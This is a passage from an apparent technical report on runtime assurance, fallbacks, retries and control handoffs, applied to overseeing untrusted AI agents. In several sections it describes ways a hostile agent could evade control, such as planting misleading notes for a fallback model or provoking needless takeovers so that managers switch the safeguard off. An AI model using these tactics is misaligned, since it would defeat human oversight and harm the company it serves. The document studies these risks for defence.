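From 20 m/s, the fallback needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. But it cannot wait until 40 metres remain, because the controller has half a second before the next check and could use it to accelerate. If the engine can add at most 2 m/s every second, the worst case is as follows:

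- The car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres.
- It reaches a speed of 20 + 2 × 0.5 = 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² ÷ (2 × 5) = 44.1 metres to stop.

The fallback must therefore take over unless at least 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres remain. For a speed *v*, a checking interval *T*, a maximum acceleration *a* and a braking rate *b*, the required distance is

d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

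If the decision logic leaves the controller in charge, the fallback can still stop the car at the next check, whatever the controller does in between. The same holds at every later check, so the car never hits the wall.

The calculation uses the worst action available to the controller, however unlikely it is. An engineer who expected the car to hold its speed would require only 10 + 40 = 50 metres, which would be enough for almost any ordinary controller. But if the controller accelerates as hard as it can with 52 metres remaining, then after half a second the car has 41.75 metres left and needs 44.1 to stop, so it hits the wall at about 17 km/h. The bound of 54.35 metres holds even against a hostile controller because it assumes nothing about the controller's goals.

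It does make assumptions about the car and the road:

| Conditions | Distance at which the fallback must take over |
| --- | --- |
| As above | 54.35 m |
| A check every 0.1 seconds | 42.81 m |
| An engine that can add 4 m/s every second | 58.9 m |
| A wet road, where braking removes only 3 m/s every second | 83.75 m |

A limit of 54.35 metres would be too short on a wet road, just as the 90-litre limit would not work for a tank whose valve closes slowly. The measurements also have to come from outside the controller, which could otherwise overstate its distance from the wall by ten metres. And "the worst action" has to include damage to the fallback, for example if the controller could overheat the brakes on a long descent.

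### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance, because it checks safety while the system is running. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the mechanism is verifiably safe, the guarantee covers the whole system for any main controller, so engineers do not have to repeat the proof when someone replaces that controller with a more complex one. This would be convenient for AI systems, which developers update often, but the guarantee still depends on an accurate model.

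The Robotarium laboratory already uses runtime assurance on programs that outside users run on its small robots over the internet. Its operators cannot examine every program, so they treat each one as a black box and adjust its commands just enough to prevent collisions.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, keeps fighter pilots from flying into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot fainted during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

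The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now. It starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a safety margin, meets the terrain. The F-16 version always uses the same roll and pull, which its designers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s. These counts probably differ because they cover different dates and types of aircraft. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, ground collisions account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these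 collisions. AFRL and Lockheed Martin developed the system together, so their figures are not independent evidence, and a count of saves leaves out any crash the system failed to prevent. Still, the 2016 recovery is hard to explain without the system, since the pilot was unconscious.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a component it relies on has failed. It should also intervene only after an alert pilot would have acted. To find that moment, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An activation after this limit does not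 count as a nuisance.

The pilot can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety margin for low flying, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch was important for pilots' trust. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off and lose its protection.

These rights suit a pilot who wants to survive. The pilot is also the main controller, so Auto GCAS allows the main controller to disable its own fallback. If engineers replaced the pilot with an untrusted autopilot that had the same controls, the guarantee would disappear. They would have to give the off switch to a person and leave the autopilot no way to operate it. They would also have to review the exceptions, because the autopilot might be able to slow the aircraft until the system no longer activates.

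### Computing recoverability during operation

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set for a braking car in advance. For complicated systems, they may be able to calculate only a small part of it, and the fallback then takes over much earlier than necessary. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by predicting the recovery from the aircraft's current state. Such predictions become more sensitive to errors in the measurements and the model as they extend further into the future.

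Running some calculations during operation can give the main controller considerably more freedom. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* combines advance and real-time calculations, which more than doubled the region the engineers could verify on an inverted pendulum. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, argue that existing methods for designing fallbacks still neglect the size of this region and set no deadline for bringing the system back on course.

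Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, go further and remove the need to verify the fallback. In their design, the decision module always stores a complete plan for keeping the system safe. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback builds a plan that starts with that command and should end in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the side of the road.
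3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

In the braking example, the plan might be "accelerate for half a second, then brake until the car stops". If 52 metres remain, the simulation shows a collision, so the module rejects the plan and continues with the previous one, which is to brake.

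Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is always safe if it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, so the system always has one to follow. This holds even if both controllers produce nonsense. They also prove that the main controller keeps full control when every command it proposes is recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

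They tested the design in simulations of F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks other researchers had developed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pair stayed 1,602 feet apart. The module also interfered less. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the module let them come within 1,600 feet and fly straighter routes. It also brought 15 aircraft through safely.

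The decision module and the simulated aircraft used the same model of an F-16, so these results are poor evidence of what happens when the model is wrong. In a separate example with seven robots, the researchers allowed for errors by checking every position the robots might reach. This check took about two milliseconds, but the robots' movements were much simpler than an aircraft's. Black-Box Simplex removes the need for a proof about the fallback, but it still needs an accurate model and a plan that is safe indefinitely.

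### Handing control back

After the fallback takes over, a rule must determine when the main controller gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched from latched systems. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger has passed. Control can then switch back and forth at the edge of the recoverable set, wearing out equipment and sometimes making the system unstable. A latched system keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other systems wait for a person to assess the problem.

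Black-Box Simplex accepts the main controller's next command as soon as a plan that includes it passes the check, even if the module rejected the previous one. In a simulation with 12 robots, the module used its stored plan ten times, and every robot still reached its target without a collision.

Returning control quickly does not weaken the safety proof, because the proof covers any command the controller might send next. But a quick return ignores what an unsafe command may reveal about the controller. A cooperative controller that comes too close to a wall may only have misjudged the distance, but if an untrusted one keeps accelerating towards walls, the operator has a reason to investigate before letting it drive again. This is particularly true because the model behind the proof may contain an error that the controller has found. For an untrusted system, a person should therefore review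 repeated takeovers even when the car is back in a safe state.

### Recoverable states in an office

Deferral applies the same general idea to AI agents by having a trusted system take over a step. But for an agent doing office work, unlike for a car or an aircraft, there is no agreed description of the states from which the office can recover.

For some narrow rules, a company can calculate when to hand over control. Suppose it must always have 150,000 euros in its account to pay salaries on Friday. The payment agent can send at most 20 transfers between two checks, and the bank limits each to 500 euros, so the agent can spend at most 10,000 euros before the next check. The bank should therefore cut off the agent if a check finds less than 160,000 euros in the account, and an ordinary program should then pay the salaries. This is the same calculation as in the braking example, with money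 instead of distance, and it holds whatever the agent is trying to do.

The bank's limits have the same role here as the engine's maximum acceleration, which physically limits what the car can do in half a second. Only permissions limit what a software agent can do. Without the bank's limits, the agent could empty the account with a single request, so no balance would be high enough to leave the agent in control.

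The 160,000-euro rule protects only Friday's salaries. The agent could still pay a fraudster 500 euros at a time, or send the company's price list to a competitor. For the rule to cover such harms, the company would have to decide what counts as recovery. It may get a mistaken payment back from an honest supplier but not from a fraudster. It can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot undo the leak of its prices. People may reasonably disagree about how much embarrassment or lost business is acceptable.

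Foo notes that engineers often lack a precise model of a chemical plant, so they may have to find the recovery region by experiment. A company could similarly test whether it can restore last week's records or recall a batch of payments. But unlike a chemical plant, a hostile agent might search for conditions that the company failed to test.

It may be easier to change the office so that more mistakes can be reversed. If a database keeps copies that the agent cannot delete, the company can recover from a deletion. If the bank holds each payment overnight, the clerk can cancel it until morning. These measures create a recoverable state, and nobody has to predict what the agent will do. They help less with disclosures, which nobody can reverse once an outsider has read the information.

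### A fallback trusted for its weakness

The reason for trusting the fallback is also different. The slow sorting program is trusted because someone has proved that it sorts correctly, and the F-16's recovery manoeuvre because engineers have verified it. A company that uses an older, weaker language model as the fallback for its payment agent usually has no such proof. The company trusts the weaker model because it considers the model unlikely to plan against it, or unable to do so successfully.

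That is a reason to expect less sabotage, but a weak model may still do the job badly, for example by paying the wrong Meyer by mistake. It also takes over in the middle of the agent's work and may have to rely on the agent's notes and files. A hostile agent could leave a false explanation in those notes that leads the fallback to make the harmful payment. In the braking example, the fallback can stop the car from any state in the recoverable set, including those a hostile controller chooses. Nobody can give the same assurance for a language model that reads what the agent left behind.

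Black-Box Simplex does not solve this problem. It can accept an unverified fallback because its decision module simulates each plan with an accurate model, and nobody has such a model of an office.

A conventional program with very few functions may therefore be a better fallback for the most serious harms. It could freeze outgoing transfers, let approved salaries through, and call the clerk. An engineer can test each function. Mehmood and colleagues suggest something similar for fast aircraft that cannot stop in the air, which could fly in non-crossing circles until people intervene. Like circling, freezing payments is only a temporary measure. It is safe for an afternoon, but if the clerk is away for two weeks, the company will owe late fees.

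### The cost of relying on a weaker fallback

The braking fallback can only stop the car, so a car under its constant control would never reach its destination. An office fallback that does the agent's work has a less obvious drawback, which grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and errors in different steps are independent. The agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and the weaker fallback 90 per cent.

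| Steps the fallback takes | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 82% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 12% |

Handing over even two steps out of 20 makes a considerable difference. In practice, the loss depends on which steps the fallback takes. It may do routine steps as well as the agent, but the steps that look dangerous are often difficult or unusual, and the weaker system is likely to do worst on those.

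A hostile agent could exploit this drawback by proposing many steps that look suspicious but are harmless, so that the fallback takes over and the work suffers. The manager might then raise the threshold for a takeover or turn the safeguard off, as pilots might after an unnecessary recovery. The company should record how often the fallback takes over and how many of those takeovers were justified, and investigate any sudden increase in takeovers before raising the threshold.

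Control engineers can reduce the number of takeovers by improving the fallback. If the car's brakes could slow it by 8 m/s every second instead of 5, the controller could keep driving until 37.8 metres remained. The simple controller in a Simplex system gives up speed and comfort to be able to recover from as many states as possible. According to Foo, it can usually recover from more states than the main controller would normally enter, so it rarely has to intervene. Better brakes do not make the fallback harder to trust, but with language models, a more capable fallback might be. It would do the agent's steps better, but the company would have less reason to trust it if its trust depended on the fallback being weak.

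Some systems do not need this arrangement. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller can meet the requirements, because the extra parts add cost, can fail, and give attackers more to target. If ordinary payment software can handle every invoice that exactly matches an order, the company can permanently assign those invoices to it and give the agent only the rest.

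## Asking for another attempt

When the payment agent produces a bad batch of transfers, the company can ask for another attempt, either from the same agent or from something else. Whether this adds safety depends on why the first attempt failed. Software engineers have studied this question since the 1970s, when they wanted programs to keep working despite undetected bugs.

### Recovery blocks

Randell, in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1978), a paper he first published in 1975, wanted programs to cope with leftover design errors as well as broken hardware. A spare part can replace an identical part that has worn out. But if a badly designed program runs again on the same input, it will usually give the same wrong answer. Randell's solution, the recovery block, therefore includes a different way of doing the job:

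1. Save the current state.
2. Run the primary routine.
3. Apply an acceptance test, a check that a result must pass before anyone uses it.
4. If the result fails, restore the saved state and run an alternate, which is another routine for the same job.
5. If no alternate passes, report an error.

Suppose a program has to find the square root of 2. The primary routine returns 1.5. The acceptance test squares this, gets 2.25 and rejects the answer. The alternate routine uses a slower method and returns 1.41421, which passes because its square is very close to 2. The test doesn't need any information about how either routine found its answer.

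In the payments office, the test might require every transfer to match an order and a delivery record that the agent cannot edit. If a draft batch fails, the company deletes it and has the clerk or an ordinary program prepare a new one.

### N-version programming

N-version programming runs several versions of a program at the same time and uses the majority's answer. Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent it, notes that a vote works the same way for any program, while recovery blocks require engineers to write a new acceptance test for each service. Voting is therefore attractive when nobody knows how to check an answer, but two versions with the same mistake can outvote a third that is right.

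The expected benefit was large. If each of three versions fails in one case in 100, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together in about three cases in 10,000. Some supporters concluded that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

Some real systems ran two versions of a program and compared their outputs instead of voting. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when the outputs of two programs differed. Both designs need a safe response when the outputs differ, and neither detects an error that the two programs share.

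### The experiment of Knight and Leveson

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on difficult problems even when they work separately. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile.

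Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used different tests for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

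Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds numbers. Others remembered that three points lie on a line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. Shared teaching does not explain the mistakes well either, because the common faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

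### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual way of writing programs, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the rival experiment had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent, even though programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. They also pointed to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics had taken part. That study tested the hypothesis that failures were independent and rejected it.

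Knight and Leveson seem to have been right about independence. Their critics also claimed that a better process would produce fewer shared failures. That remained possible, but nobody had tested it in a controlled comparison.

Voting greatly reduced failures in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson never claimed it was useless. An average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while an average group of three failed about 40 times. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have failed only about once in a million cases. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failures by a factor of more than 30.

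Such an error is particularly serious when lives depend on the software. Aviation regulators in effect allowed critical aircraft systems one failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at such levels of reliability.

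### How a shared cause limits repetition

Repetition can stop helping when failures are not independent. If they are independent and each attempt fails with probability 0.1, three attempts all fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or once in 1,000 cases.

Now suppose that 0.02 of that 0.1 comes from a cause that makes every attempt fail, such as an ambiguous instruction. In the other 98 per cent of cases, each attempt fails independently with probability 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0816, so that the total for one attempt is still 0.1. The probability that three attempts all fail is then

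0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

In general, if *p* is the probability that one attempt fails and *c* is the part with a shared cause, *n* attempts all fail with probability

c + (1 − c) · ((p − c) / (1 − c))ⁿ

| Attempts | All fail, independent failures | All fail, shared cause of 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

The second attempt is still worthwhile because it removes almost three quarters of the failures. After the third, almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, and further attempts cannot bring the total below 2 per cent.

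The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise a successful attempt. Without a test, the company would have several answers and could choose between them only by a vote.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and researchers have begun to measure how often these versions fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs shared the mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

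Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. But more than half of the programs never failed, and a single bad one caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting a program that better testing might have removed.

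*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24 per cent. Varying the instructions had little effect, and no combination did better than the best single model.

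The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake. Attempts that fail in different ways can therefore be less independent than they appear. The study used contest problems and left out the largest models, so its exact percentages may not apply to current agents doing office work.

Models also share errors outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong answers. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13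 per cent. These percentages apply only when both models are wrong, so they cannot be used as *c* in the formula above.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

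It is less clear whether mistakes will become more independent as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both results may be correct. Neither supports assuming that a new model's mistakes are independent without measuring the overlap.

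These studies measured mistakes rather than intentions. In resampling, the untrusted system itself makes another attempt. The general difficulty is that an aim shared by all attempts can cause them to fail in the same way.

### An independent acceptance test

A recovery block can't catch errors that its test misses, and a test can share the errors of the code it checks. Knight and Leveson thought that people who write test data are likely to overlook the same things as programmers. In a study of eight versions of a program, Leveson and a colleague found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that made versions fail together.

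Language models that check other models have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that both models gave. This is another reason for the clerk to phone the supplier instead of relying on a second model.

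A good test can identify correct answers that a majority vote misses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, so a perfect test could have found the correct answer to all of those. Part of that 98.4 per cent is luck, because 15 guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the right one.

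If the test is imperfect, more attempts can also do harm. Suppose the agent misreads a contract every time, and the test misses the mistake in 10 per cent of attempts, independently. A wrong payment gets through 10 per cent of the time with one attempt, 27 per cent with up to three, and 65 per cent with up to ten. The company should therefore allow few attempts and send the case to the clerk when they run out.

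### A different source for the alternate

The alternate does not have to be as good as the agent. Suppose the agent fails 10 per cent of the time and a simpler program fails 20 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons. They fail together in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of cases. In the earlier calculation, the agent could not get below 2 per cent however many attempts it made.

If the alternate also has to be a language model, changing the model is more useful than rewording the request. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the two models whose failures overlapped least achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain with three programs, compared with an average of 43 per cent. But models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both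 got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the models. The payments office could run both candidates on a few hundred old invoices with known answers and count how often both fail on the same invoice.

### Actions that can be undone

Another attempt is safe only if the company can reverse the effects of the first. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell, 2025) describes recovery blocks as a method for isolated processes. When processes exchange information, undoing one can require undoing the others, which Randell called the domino effect. For example, if the payment agent enters a wrong address in the supplier list, another program may use it to send purchase orders. The company can restore the list in a second, but it also has to recall the orders, and some suppliers may already have shipped goods.

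The simplest precaution is to test the result before it leaves the agent's workspace. The agent prepares a draft batch, and the bank receives it only after it passes the test. A failed draft then wastes some time, but nobody outside the office has to undo anything.

Restoring the earlier state also requires reverting the agent's notes and temporary files, which could mislead the alternate just as they could mislead a fallback model. The company should still keep a copy of the rejected work where neither the agent nor the alternate can reach it. Otherwise the reset would erase the evidence needed to find out why the first attempt failed.

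## When and how control changes hands

Control passes from one party to another in a fallback takeover, an approval gate and a second attempt by an alternate. This handoff can fail even if both parties are good at their jobs. For example, the person may not be ready, or instructions the agent sent earlier may still be running.

### The parts of the delay

Suppose the payment agent starts sending money to a fraudster. Before an override can work, someone has to notice the problem, understand it, have the authority to intervene, and act. The action then has to take effect. In the payments office, the delays might be:

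| Part of the delay | What happens | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | The clerk reads an alert from the bank | 4 |
| Understanding | The clerk compares the transfers with the invoices | 6 |
| Having authority | The clerk waits for the manager to permit a freeze | 15 |
| Acting | The clerk logs in and orders the freeze | 1 |
| Taking effect | The bank's servers apply the freeze | 2 |

If the agent can send *r* transfers a minute of at most *m* euros each, the most it can send before the freeze is

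H = r · m · (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅)

At one transfer a minute and a limit of 500 euros per transfer, the possible loss over 28 minutes is 14,000 euros. A better cancel button would save a minute or two. If the clerk could freeze payments without asking the manager, the delay would fall to 13 minutes and the possible loss to 6,500 euros. Halving the agent's transfer rate would also halve the possible loss, even on days when the clerk is slow.

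People sometimes fail to act. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may press. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

### How long drivers need

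*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take control from cars that handle at least their own steering and speed. The studies' mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds, but ranged from less than one second to almost 20.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with three methods of analysis. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing another task that required looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

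A quick takeover isn't necessarily a good one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang et al., 2025) cites the meta-analysis as showing that drivers with more time available generally take longer and perform better, although the meta-analysis itself measured only time, not performance. Drivers apparently use some of the extra time to understand the situation. Martens and Zhang (2020) add in their slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that the meta-analysis reports averages, so individual drivers may have needed much longer, and that collisions are outliers.

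The designer therefore has to allow for slow responses. In the earlier example of the unmatched invoice, the clerk took five minutes on average to reply, and the chance of a reply in the next minute stayed the same however long the bank had already waited. To get a reply 99 times out of 100, the bank would have to hold the transfer for 5 × ln 100, or about 23 minutes.

In an experiment, the researchers decide when the car asks for help. When an agent is untrusted, the bank or another outside component has to issue the alert and start timing the handover.

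### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but does not recognise her as a pedestrian |
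| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A warning sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. They relied on the operator to take over if the danger was real. But the system did not warn her when the pause began, and she was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact.

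The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, and for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

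An attentive operator could probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But a warning 1.2 seconds before impact would have given the operator less than half the average takeover time in the driving studies. A design that relies on a person has to warn them early. For the last moments, it also needs an automatic fallback that acts while recovery is still possible and that the main system cannot delay.

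### An override that expired

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on the aircraft triggered MCAS, and the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

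The pilots could counter MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels, but it could start again about five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor reading was still too high. On the first flight, operated by Lion Air, the crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

MCAS's design let it repeatedly undo a pilot's override, even though it had no goals and wasn't resisting anyone. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. If a crew reversed only 2 degrees each time, five activations would leave the stabilizer 2.5 degrees out of position. The pilots could cut off the electric trim altogether with two separate switches, but they first had to work out what was happening.

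Boeing's redesign compares the readings of two sensors, activates only once per event, and never pushes the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The payments office needs similar rules. If the clerk cancels a transfer, the cancellation should also cover the invoice and last until the clerk lifts it. The bank should also limit the combined amount that all the attempts can move.

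### When authority or technology is missing

Perez measured how often harmful AI systems are stopped by having two language models from rival companies independently classify 1,400 incidents from a public database. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of them, and nothing interrupted the system in 972 of those (about 80 per cent). In the other 241, a company, regulator or court usually stopped the system, and only 32 systems had a built-in technical stop that worked in real time.

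Among the 972 incidents without a stop, people had a way to stop the system but did not use it in 340. In the other 632, a stop was possible but some necessary element was missing. In 506 of these it was legal or institutional authority, and in 126 it was technology that someone would have had to build. The proportions were very different for agents:

| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
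| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems that are not agents | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agents that act over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

The operator of an agent may therefore be fully entitled to stop it but unable to. However, there were only 35 such cases among agents, and 23 of the 30 with missing technology involved vehicles or robots. Six involved software agents, too few to draw many conclusions about office work.

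The study has other weaknesses. The two models agreed in only about 60 per cent of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and their ratings of how autonomous a system was were less consistent than their ratings of what stopped it. Perez also counted deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as cases of missing authority, which raises that column's total. A database of harms will also miss many cases in which someone stopped a system in time. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped.

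The company needs to decide in advance who may take control and how they will do it. It can let many people freeze payments but only a few resume them, because an unnecessary freeze usually costs less than a fraudulent transfer. This doesn't hold for every system, since stopping an escalator without cause can injure the people on it.

### How people approve and interrupt agents

An operator with the authority and means to stop an agent must still decide when to do so. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports data on how users made this decision with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. New users let the agent work without having to approve each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work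 it does in response to one message), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

These users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it. This is a sensible way to save time if they can undo what the agent has done. It does not work for an irreversible action, such as sending a confidential file, because the interruption comes too late. The company should require approval for irreversible actions and rely on interruptions for the rest.

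The data do not show how many harmful actions users missed, and experienced users may have given the agent different tasks. In another 2026 publication, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the approval rate does not show how many requests the users read.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents in August 2026. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the advice suggests that organisations may first want to run experiments during office hours, when more people can oversee them. Organisations can extend the experiments to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The advice also recommends that named people or groups be responsible for what an agent does.

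### What happens if nobody responds

A transfer-of-control strategy also has to cover the case where the operator does not respond. In Electric Elves, many of the best strategies let the agent make the decision itself when its user did not answer. An untrusted agent should normally pause instead.

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind. Gulf News reports that after one of the company's most severe monitoring alerts, the relevant activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If the engineer on call sleeps through the page, the activity should therefore pause rather than continue. But it can still run during those 30 minutes, in which a payment agent making one 500-euro transfer a minute could send 15,000 euros.

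OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automatic shutdown doesn't have to wait for a person, but every false alarm stops legitimate work. It suits actions such as large transfers, where an unnecessary pause does much less damage than a missed alarm.

The monitor can also stop reporting. In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance on incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity. The bank should therefore stop sending transfers if it loses contact with the program that checks them.

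Access that expires works in a similar way. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends keeping the credentials an agent uses to log in to other systems valid for the shortest practical time. If the payment agent's bank login lasts one hour and the clerk's attempt to revoke it fails, the agent still loses access within the hour. This works only if the agent cannot renew the login itself.

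### Stopping an agent with work in progress

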